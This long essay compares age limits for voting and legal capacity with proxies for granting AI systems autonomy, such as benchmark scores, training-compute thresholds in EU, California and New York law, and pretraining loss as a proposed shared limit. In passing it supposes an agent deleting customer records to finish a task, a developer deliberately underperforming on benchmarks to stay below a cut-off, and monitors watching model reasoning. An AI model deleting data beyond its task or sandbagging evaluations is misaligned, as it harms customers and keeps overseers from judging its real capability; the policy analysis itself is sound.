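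In 2012, the philosopher Nicholas Munn made an argument from consistency, which Nelkin sets out. Under the Australian law he described, a 14-year-old could be criminally liable, on the assumption that someone of that age understands that an act is wrong and punishable. One of the few legal tests of the capacity to vote comes from a 2001 American case, *Doe v. Rowe*, and excludes only people who cannot understand the nature and effect of voting well enough to make a choice. Passing that test is no harder than understanding that an act is wrong and punishable, so a state that punishes 14-year-olds can't consistently say that they are too immature to vote. But the state could also become consistent by raising the age of criminal liability. Munn's comparison is therefore better at showing that the two age limits are inconsistent than at showing which one should change.

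#### Cook's case against any minimum age

Cook (2013), in *Against a Minimum Voting Age*, rejects age limits on voting, which are supposed to use age as a proxy for political maturity. Any detailed account of the knowledge and moral judgement that a mature voter needs would favour some citizens' outlook, and others could reasonably reject it. Maturity also has no sharp boundary, which leads to a sorites paradox. If a person is mature on their 18th birthday, they were surely mature the day before, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that one-year-olds are mature.

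Matthew Clayton defends age limits with a puzzle about a man who receives $10,000 each time he accepts an imperceptible increase in pain. Every step looks worth taking, but the man ends up rich and in agony, so he should decide beforehand where to stop. Lawmakers can likewise fix an age in advance. Cook replies that the puzzle depends on money and pain coming in definite amounts, which maturity does not.

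This is the weaker of Cook's two objections. Speed limits make sense even though no single speed separates safe driving from dangerous driving, because risk rises with speed and lawmakers can weigh it against the value of arriving sooner. An age limit needs only a similarly gradual change in risk with age. The objection about disagreement is harder to answer, and it also applies to companies that want different things from a coding agent.

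Cook would replace an age limit with voluntary registration. People would register in person by giving their name, address and date of birth and signing their consent to the rules of the ballot, and they would both register and vote in private. The process is meant to establish literacy and independence without anyone having to define maturity. Cook accepts that literacy tests have an ugly history, and would allow this one only where everybody has had a fair chance to learn to read.

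Cook uses Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes on questions with a right answer, to argue that letting in so many children would not lead to worse decisions. As Cook applies it, adding less competent voters improves the outcome as long as the average voter still does better than chance. That is too strong, because adding such voters can also make the outcome worse. If 100 voters each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Adding 100 more who are right 51% of the time lowers that to about 94%. In an electorate of millions, though, the majority would be almost certain to be right either way, so Cook's practical conclusion still holds.

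The bigger problem is that Cook's test is also a proxy. It treats filling in a form as evidence that someone can choose independently, but a determined parent could coach a six-year-old to fill one in. Cook has replaced age with another easily checked measure and set the cut-off much lower. That may be the right policy for voting, where wrongly giving someone the vote does so little harm.

### Several capacities behind one birthday

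One large international study supports Nelkin's distinction between reasoning and self-control. In *Adolescents’ cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity*, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. The tasks included a planning puzzle, an intelligence test, a gambling game, choices between a small reward now and a larger one later, a simulated driving game and a measure of resistance to peer influence. Cognitive capacity, which underlies logical thinking, reached adult levels at around 16, but psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations, did so only after 18. An earlier study of more than 900 people in the same age range, summarised in *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*, also put cognitive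 maturity at 16 and full psychosocial maturity in the twenties.

The 2019 study compared people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people as they grew up. Very little research has tracked self-control in the same people after middle childhood, according to *A Longitudinal Study of Adolescent-to-Young Adult Executive Function Development* (2025), and the shape and speed of development can differ with the test and the sample. The pooled result also hides large differences between countries. In *Coming of Age*, a dissertation on the same sample, Icenogle (2018) found the expected gap in the United States but no discernible age pattern on one or both measures in some other countries, such as Kenya and Jordan. In others, self-control matured at the same age as cognitive capacity or earlier. Icenogle thought the case for separate age limits was reasonable for the United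 States but unclear elsewhere.

Where the gap does exist, a single age limit cannot fit both capacities. Suppose people reason like adults at 16 and restrain themselves like adults at 20. A limit of 18 for everything would bar 16- and 17-year-olds from decisions that need only careful thought, and would let 18- and 19-year-olds make decisions that need more restraint than they have. Moving the limit would reduce one error but increase the other. Icenogle and colleagues therefore recommend a lower age for matters that depend mainly on reasoning and a higher age for those that depend substantially on self-control.

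The software company has the same problem if it gives its agent every permission at a score of 90%. Editing a web page mainly takes programming skill. Using the customer database also takes restraint, because the agent must leave the records alone even when deleting them would be the quickest way to finish a task. A programming cut-off that is right for editing web pages could easily be wrong for database access.

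### How the law softens the line

Legislators and judges have several ways of making an age limit less blunt. The simplest is to use different ages for different acts. The US Constitution protects the right to vote from age 18, but requires members of the House of Representatives to be at least 25, senators 30 and the president 35. Many places also grant new drivers privileges in stages.

Separate age limits can still influence one another. Legislators, judges and lawyers often defend a new limit by pointing to an existing one, usually 18 or 21, when they should ask what the new rule is for. AI regulators can make the same mistake if they borrow a cut-off from a rule with a different purpose, because the reasons for that cut-off may not apply to the new rule.

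A rebuttable presumption uses age to set a default that evidence can overturn. In the Australian system that Munn described, courts presumed that children aged 10 to 14 were not criminally responsible unless the prosecution proved that the child knew the act was wrong and subject to punishment. Above that range, courts assumed that the child understood. A company could use benchmark scores similarly. It could deny its agent access to live systems below 80%, and between 80% and 95% allow access only if the team requesting it showed that the agent obeys prohibitions. Inconclusive evidence would then mean no access, whereas an instruction simply to review the middle cases would leave the outcome unspecified.

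In *Capacity Testing as a Means for Increasing Political Inclusion*, Munn proposes that everyone above a set age (ideally 14, though he considers 16 more realistic) should get the vote automatically. Younger people could earn it early by passing an optional test, as could people whom the state has excluded because of a cognitive disability. The test has three questions, based on the standard in *Doe v. Rowe*. The first asks what people will do on election day to pick the next governor, the second asks how the winner will be decided, and the third describes two positions and asks the person to choose one. Each answer earns up to two points, and four points are enough to pass.

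Because the test can only add voters, Munn can answer most of the usual objections. Schools already run exams, so one more short test would cost little. Officials would gain almost nothing by corrupting it, since a young person who passes unfairly gets the vote only a few years early. Cultural bias matters less when the questions cover only what every voter needs to know. Young people who fail will still get the vote when they reach the age limit. Nelkin asks why the state shouldn't give the test to everyone if it is good enough to override the age limit. The best answer is that a test used only below the limit can't take the vote away from anyone above it.

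Munn is less convincing on coaching. He argues that it doesn't matter how people became capable as long as they are, but a child can memorise "people will go to the polls and vote" without understanding it. The scoring also lets someone pass with full marks on the first two questions and none on the third, even though the legal standard requires the ability to make a choice. A minimum mark on each question would fix that, and minimum marks would also help with any benchmark that adds up scores for different abilities.

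Courts can also set the age limit aside and assess the individual directly. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if the child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what it involves. Doctors now call this Gillick competence and assess it for each treatment, so a 14-year-old may be competent to accept a vaccination but not heart surgery. English courts later held that a judge may override a competent child's refusal of life-saving treatment, even though the child could have validly consented to it. Treating refusal differently from consent makes sense if a mistaken refusal would lead to death.

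### Four criteria for a legal definition of age

Ratelband's request raises the question of why the law should count years. Boni-Saenz compares three definitions of age for adults: the time since birth, the biological condition of the body, and the age a person feels. He judges them by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a definition captures facts that the legal system needs. Administrability covers the cost of applying it and whether it gives clear answers. Autonomy here means a person's ability to define and direct their own life, not an AI agent's freedom from supervision. Antisubordination concerns equality between social groups, including whether a definition encourages stereotypes or distributes benefits unfairly.

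These criteria conflict. A biological measure could be more accurate, since two people born on the same day may differ greatly in health and remaining lifespan, but the state would need to test people and keep up with the science. Felt age gives people the most say over their own identity, but officials could not check it. Boni-Saenz sees three options: to stop using age as a meaningful legal category for adults, to define it differently in different contexts, or to keep counting years and adjust existing laws.

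Accuracy and administrability apply to AI proxies unchanged. Equality applies through the people a system affects. If the coding company also sells a support agent and tests it only in English, the score may lead to more false grants in Spanish, and Spanish-speaking customers will bear the consequences. The self-determination criterion may not carry over, because it assumes a subject with a life of its own to direct.

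### Where the comparison fails

Age is hard to game because time passes at the same rate for everyone. Engineers can optimize for a benchmark, and the score may then rise much faster than competence. Munn's coached schoolchild is a mild version of the same problem. A person who has turned 18 also stays over 18, but an update can make an agent better at programming and worse at keeping to its limits, so a permission based on the old version's score needs to be reviewed.

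Human development also follows a roughly known order, though differences between countries make it less regular than the law assumes. A person's age is therefore evidence of many abilities that nobody has tested. Skilled people also usually have a good deal of common sense, so an employer who hires a 30-year-old accountant does not need to ask whether she knows that a company's records are worth keeping. A model's score supports no such inference, as GPT-6 Astra's botched pilot experiment at Epoch AI showed, so a company has to check separately whether the model has common sense.

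False grants can also do more widespread harm with AI systems than with voters. One incompetent voter has one vote among millions, and the jury theorem works because voters make at least some of their mistakes independently. Copies of the same model share the same weaknesses, so they lack the protection that Cook finds in large numbers. If a thousand companies give database access to the same agent, and an unusual error message leads it to delete a table, it may do so at all of them.

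Some of the best arguments for age limits have little force for AI. Cook lists four common reasons for preferring an age limit to a test: officials may abuse tests, failing one may hurt people's self-esteem, exclusion by age is only temporary, and age is easier to defend in public than a contested idea of maturity. The worries about abuse and public justification still apply to AI. But nobody has shown that a coding agent suffers from failing a test, and it does not become competent with age. Engineers can also run a copy of the agent through thousands of simulated emergencies and then delete it, which they could not do with a person. Because direct testing is easier for AI than for people, a company that relies on one crude score has less excuse than an electoral office that relies on age.

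The most disputed difference is fairness. Nelkin, Cook and Munn believe that refusing the vote to a competent young person wrongs that person, so they put the burden of proof on those who favor exclusion. If an AI system has no interests, refusing it authority wrongs nobody, though it may cost its owner money and deprive customers of a useful service. The burden of proof can then fall on whoever wants the authority granted.

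That position depends on what AI systems are. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think that some future digital minds might be sentient or have some other claim to moral or political status, but caution that human norms will not always suit them. Forrest, a former American judge, expects courts to face hard choices between competing claims of harm, agency and responsibility in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024). Neither view implies that today's coding agents have a right to more authority. Hubbard (2011), in *Do Androids Dream?*, proposes that an artificial system would earn the legal right to be a person if it had complex thought and communication, a sense of itself with a concern for its own plan of life, and the ability to live in a community with others on the basis of at least mutual self-interest. Hubbard's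 proposal tests capacities directly rather than using a proxy such as age, and an ordinary benchmark covers at most part of the first requirement.

#### Digital minds as minors

Some people take the comparison with children literally. They ask whether a digital mind, if courts ever made it a legal person, would be a minor until it turned 18, like a human being, or whether its age would be irrelevant, as it is for a corporation. Using New York law as the example, they also ask what would follow if it were a minor. The developer might become something like a parent or guardian, with a duty to provide computing power and electricity in place of food and shelter. Training methods that caused distress might count as abuse, and releasing a model to the public before its 18th birthday might count as child labour. The developer might also find it harder to avoid liability by arguing that the model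 is a separate legal person, because New York makes parents pay for some of the damage their children cause on purpose.

The 18-year limit makes little sense for a model, which may be obsolete within two years and does not mature simply by getting older. *Legal Personhood* sets out a test for digital minds that claim rights. The test begins with whether the claimant can understand the right in question, which seems a better starting point than age.

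The idea of a guardian is more useful, and it doesn't require the agent to be a person. In *Nolechek v. Gesuale*, where a father had let his unlicensed 16-year-old son ride a motorcycle, New York's highest court held that parents have a duty to protect others from a child's careless use of a dangerous instrument, at least when they know about its use and can control it. A company that gives its coding agent the power to delete customer records likewise knows what the agent can access and can take that access away.

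## Training compute and parameter count

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest AI proxy to check. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Laws in the EU, California and New York set compute thresholds, but none uses them to decide how much a model may do without a person's approval.

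### Estimating compute

For a language model, the standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

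6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. The same model would exceed the threshold if it were trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

Compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that speed, training the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 33,000 chips a week, and in practice it would take more because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A cloud company that knows how many chips a developer rented, and for how long, can therefore check the developer's compute figure without seeing the model.

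Parameter count is a weaker measure because it leaves out the training data. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would take less than a tenth of the compute. Parameter count is also misleading for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. The formula includes only the active parameters, so training a 600-billion-parameter model that uses 40 billion at a time on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a little over half the compute needed to train the 70-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens, even though the larger model has more than eight times as many parameters. Heim and Koessler add that developers can delete parameters after training without necessarily making the model less capable, so a parameter cut-off would be easy to evade.

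### Compute cut-offs in current law

| Law | Cut-off | Duties above it | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | The Commission can amend it |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | A state department sends recommendations to the Legislature every year, the first by 1 January 2027 |
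| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Much the same as California's, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | A state office can recommend changes in yearly reports from 2028 |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (law as of 27 July 2026). Evidence can overturn this presumption, as it can the Australian presumption about children's criminal responsibility. A developer can try to show that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. A Commission explanation lists capability tests, the number of users and access to tools among the grounds for adding one.

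A developer whose model crosses the threshold can also lose an exemption. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) notes that developers who release models under a free and open-source licence can avoid some of the AI Act's transparency duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) lists fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and the power to ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market.

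The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. In April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended other parts of the Act in July, left it at 10^25.

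California enacted its law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the compute total, as well as the original training run. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The framework requirement applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When the Department of Technology recommends a new definition, it must consider how early a developer could know whether the law applies, how simple the calculation is, and whether outsiders could check it. These criteria favour keeping compute as the measure, even if the threshold changes.

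New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts compute as California does, but gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents. The office that runs the scheme can make rules to implement the act, but the text does not expressly let it change the compute threshold, so changing the threshold presumably requires a new law.

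New York comes closest to making deployment depend on compute. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a model above the cut-off in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, but doesn't describe how the model behaves.

These cut-offs trigger duties for developers and grant no autonomy to models. If the software company's coding agent ran on the 70-billion-parameter model, the company could infer from the EU's cut-off only that the presumption did not apply to the model's developer, which is not evidence that the agent can safely change live systems. Anyone writing a rule that did use compute to grant autonomy would also have to decide whether more compute should mean more autonomy or less, since it suggests both greater skill and greater capacity for harm.

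### Heim and Koessler's case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look, in large part because a developer can estimate it while planning the training run, before there is a model to test. If the estimate is above the cut-off, the developer can secure its computers before the run begins, which reduces the risk of theft during training.

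Compute also tracks cost. At the optimistic 2024 price that Heim and Koessler use, renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. Most start-ups and universities would therefore fall below a high cut-off. Compute is also hard to manipulate, because using less of it with the same architecture and algorithm generally makes the model worse. A developer could much more easily make a model do badly on a benchmark to stay below a capability cut-off.

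Compute is linked to risk only indirectly. It correlates imperfectly with pretraining loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.9 and nothing else connected compute with risk, compute and risk would have a correlation of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Under the normal model from earlier, a regulator who reviewed the fifth of models with the most compute would catch about 94% of the riskiest 1%. About 19 of every 20 reviews would be of models outside that group, which is tolerable if a review is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. The same correlation would be far too weak to justify approving or banning a model without review.

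Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and warn against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. They think regulators should use it to require notification, testing and risk assessment, then choose safeguards based on the results. They allow some precautions from the start, such as tighter security, provided that the developer can drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary. They also think that most AI rules should not depend on compute. A hiring tool of any size can discriminate, so rules about discrimination should depend on what a system is used for.

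### Hooker's objections and the replies

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made a prominent case against these cut-offs in 2024, while heading the research lab Cohere For AI. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her case for policymakers. Her central objection is that capability depends on much more than compute, including data quality, architecture and what developers do to a model after pretraining. On some tasks, performance has fallen as compute rose.

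One of Cohere's examples is Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B despite having less than a twentieth as many parameters. This alone is evidence only against parameter count, because a small model may have been trained on far more text. But training compute also ranks these two models in the wrong order. Their developers gave training sets of about 15 trillion tokens for Llama and 3.5 trillion for Falcon, which implies 7.2 × 10^23 and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the better model used less than a fifth as much compute.

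Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that smaller models do sometimes outperform larger ones, but the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If a dangerous new ability is likely to appear in those models first, a regulator can find it by testing them. This is a good defence of using compute to find the models at the frontier. Hooker's examples count heavily against using it to rank two particular models, but much less against this use. However, the article doesn't address what a regulator should do a year or two later, when much smaller models have the same ability.

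Hooker also objects that capability is not the same as risk, which depends on where and how people use a model. Heim and Koessler agree, which is one reason they want compute to trigger an assessment but not settle its outcome. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with those for low birth weight and aircraft collision risk, where researchers have established a clear relationship with harm. But regulators use cruder triggers elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users, although a platform with 44 million is not much safer.

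Developers might also engineer models to stay just under the cut-off. Heim and Koessler reply that using less compute makes a model worse, but this holds only if the law counts all the compute that improves a model. Developers have since found more ways to improve a model with compute that the law doesn't count.

The practical dispute is over what could replace compute thresholds. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on "the system's actual risks". Transformer points out that measuring those risks for every new model would require thousands of expensive tests, mostly on models nobody expects to be dangerous, and that start-ups would struggle to pay for them. California's 2025 law kept a compute threshold.

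### How compute and capability come apart

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of a model's training compute, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a more capable model. In a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI described how pretraining compute was becoming a less reliable guide to capability.

Reinforcement learning is one reason training compute can be a poor proxy for capability. OpenAI's o1, assumed to be built on GPT-4o, had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and more time to process each question. It scored 77% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 50%. Epoch AI estimated that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Reinforcement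 learning also raised the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pretraining compute, because later training usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. That advice is now outdated. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. California and New York are right to count both, but adding them together solves only part of the problem, because an operation used for reasoning training may improve a model far more than one used for pretraining. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model added 20% more compute for reinforcement learning, the model might solve problems that were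 far beyond it before. Its total would still be only 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would take 59% more compute, rather than 20%, to reach the EU's threshold.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger one, creates a larger gap between a model's own training compute and the total compute behind its performance. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute. Most of the compute had gone into training the teacher, which is left out when only the student's training is counted. A related technique uses a stronger model to write training text. For Microsoft's phi-4, producing that text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, an unusually high share.

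Laws differ in how they treat distilled models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the EU's guidelines include the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model meets the 10^23 FLOP threshold for a general-purpose model. A distilled model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP would therefore still count if the original model was over the threshold. An early version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, explicitly covered some distilled models, but the amended definition does not mention them. Counting the original model's compute is the better approach, although it is hard to apply when a developer distills a rival's model and does not know how much compute went into it.

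A model can also become more capable after training, with no increase in training compute, if its operator lets it reason for longer, try a problem several times or use tools such as a web browser. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, whose access to tools and databases makes the underlying Claude model a much better programmer. If the software company gives its coding agent a command line and ten times as long to think, the agent's legal status stays the same even though it is now more able to repair or damage live systems.

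### How fast a fixed cut-off decays

Better architectures and training methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, what takes *C* operations today will take *C* / 3^*t* after *t* years. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP when lawmakers set the threshold would take 3.3 × 10^24 a year later and about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. The training run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP would match the original 10^25 model after five months. After a little over four years, 10^23 FLOP would be enough, the level at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

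The cost of reaching the same capability falls faster than the compute required, because the price of computation falls too. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with the threefold annual fall in compute, this would cut the cost of the original $7 million run to about $400,000 in two years. Many more companies could then afford such a run, and it would fall well below the cut-off.

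Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued for two years, the frontier would rise from 10^25 FLOP to 1.6 × 10^26, and a regulator who wants to watch only the most advanced models should raise the threshold to match. A regulator who wants to keep watching a particular dangerous capability should instead lower it to 1.1 × 10^24, assuming the compute needed to reach that capability falls about threefold a year. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of 144.

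Both the EU and California have mostly chosen to keep their rules focused on the most advanced models as the frontier moves. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those models, and California's department must recommend definitions that keep the law aimed at the frontier. This limits the burden on smaller companies, but it leaves out cheaper models that later acquire the capabilities that justified the original cut-off. California's Legislature acknowledged in the law itself that models behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The EU can respond sooner because the Commission can designate a smaller model individually, if it finds out about it.

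Epoch AI notes that regularly updating the compute threshold could solve the problem if better pretraining methods were the only change. Updates work less well for reinforcement learning and distillation, which raise some models' capabilities far above what their compute would suggest and leave others unchanged, so no single adjustment to the threshold is right for both groups. Schultzberg's release rule failed because of a similar hidden group.

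A possible remedy is to measure effective compute, the amount of compute a model would have needed to reach the same performance without algorithmic improvements. If a new method achieves with 10^24 FLOP what once took 4 × 10^24, the model's effective compute is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies can use this measure internally, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it for now. Developers would have to reveal more about their methods, nobody can calculate effective compute reliably before training, and people first have to agree on how to measure performance. A measure based on a benchmark has all of that benchmark's faults, including how easily it can be gamed. Pretraining loss is smoother and harder to game, but it is less closely related to what the model can do in practice.

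## Pretraining loss as a shared limit

Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text that its developers kept out of training, measured before later stages such as reinforcement learning. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that rival developers use it to set limits they would agree not to cross. Twelve days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. Both men published figures that laboratories almost never share, so readers can check much of their disagreement against data.

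### How loss and perplexity work

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Someone gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Repeating this for every token in the test text and averaging the results gives the loss:

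loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*)

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and each *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, and their average, 0.768, is the loss. The perplexity is *e*^0.768, or about 2.15, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

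Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because text that a computer can predict well takes less space to store. Good prediction requires more than grammar. To predict the next line of a program, for example, a model has to track what each variable holds and what the program is for. Loss can therefore indicate general ability, although it measures prediction and not success at any task.

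### Why loss can be more informative than compute

Training compute is one input to pretraining, while loss measures the result. With a more efficient training method or better training data, a developer using the same amount of compute will report a lower loss.

Those improvements are now large enough to affect which models meet legal compute thresholds. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often much less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange. These models fall below the compute cut-offs in California and New York, though some of them advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

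Loss is harder for outsiders to check than compute, however, because nobody can measure it without running the model.

### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. The latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, is at 0.761, and an unreleased model from November is at 0.732.

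Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that as loss fell, models first became fluent in conversation and later reached expert level in cybersecurity. At a loss of about 0.76, they began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. At that loss, a model would give the correct next token a probability of about one half, as a geometric mean over the test text.

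OpenAI may reach the limit soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to figures OpenAI produced for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. At the faster rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the slower rate, it would take about 17 and 28 months. The faster rate rests on less than a year of data, and OpenAI concedes that its test text is small, so neither forecast is precise.

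Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and challenge the safety arguments for them before anyone uses them. He also proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Further limits and milestones would follow.

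Pretraining loss condenses broad ability into one number and, unlike benchmark scores, does not max out. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and a sharp fall can be a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. But as Stanciuc points out, Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. The milestone is also unsettled, because someone would have to decide how to measure whether monitoring is good enough. That requires a second proxy, and nobody has yet proposed a number for it.

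#### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four problems that Pachocki acknowledges in his essay. Two of them, the difficulty of comparing laboratories and progress outside pretraining, are central to Kaplan's reply.

Loss is also not tied to evaluations that anyone can act on. A safety team cannot tell from a loss of 0.70 whether to test for hacking or for biological weapons, or which safeguard to add. The link between losses and abilities has so far been clear only in hindsight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

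The last problem is that nobody knows how low loss can go, so it is hard to tell how large an advance a given drop represents. Loss can't reach zero because some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.20, the same fall removes only a seventh.

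### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan agrees with Pachocki that AI systems must not be left to improve themselves without human oversight. But he objects to using pretraining loss as the limit, citing scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
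| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

#### Loss leaves out reinforcement learning

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index, because the improvement came after pretraining. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

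Capability can improve for years with little change in pretraining loss. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after pretraining. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have prevented very little of that progress. Since early 2026, by contrast, loss has fallen several times faster than before, but capability scores have not accelerated nearly as much.

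Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained versions of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts capability from loss and release date. At a fixed loss, capability rose by 6.9 index points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a limit, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

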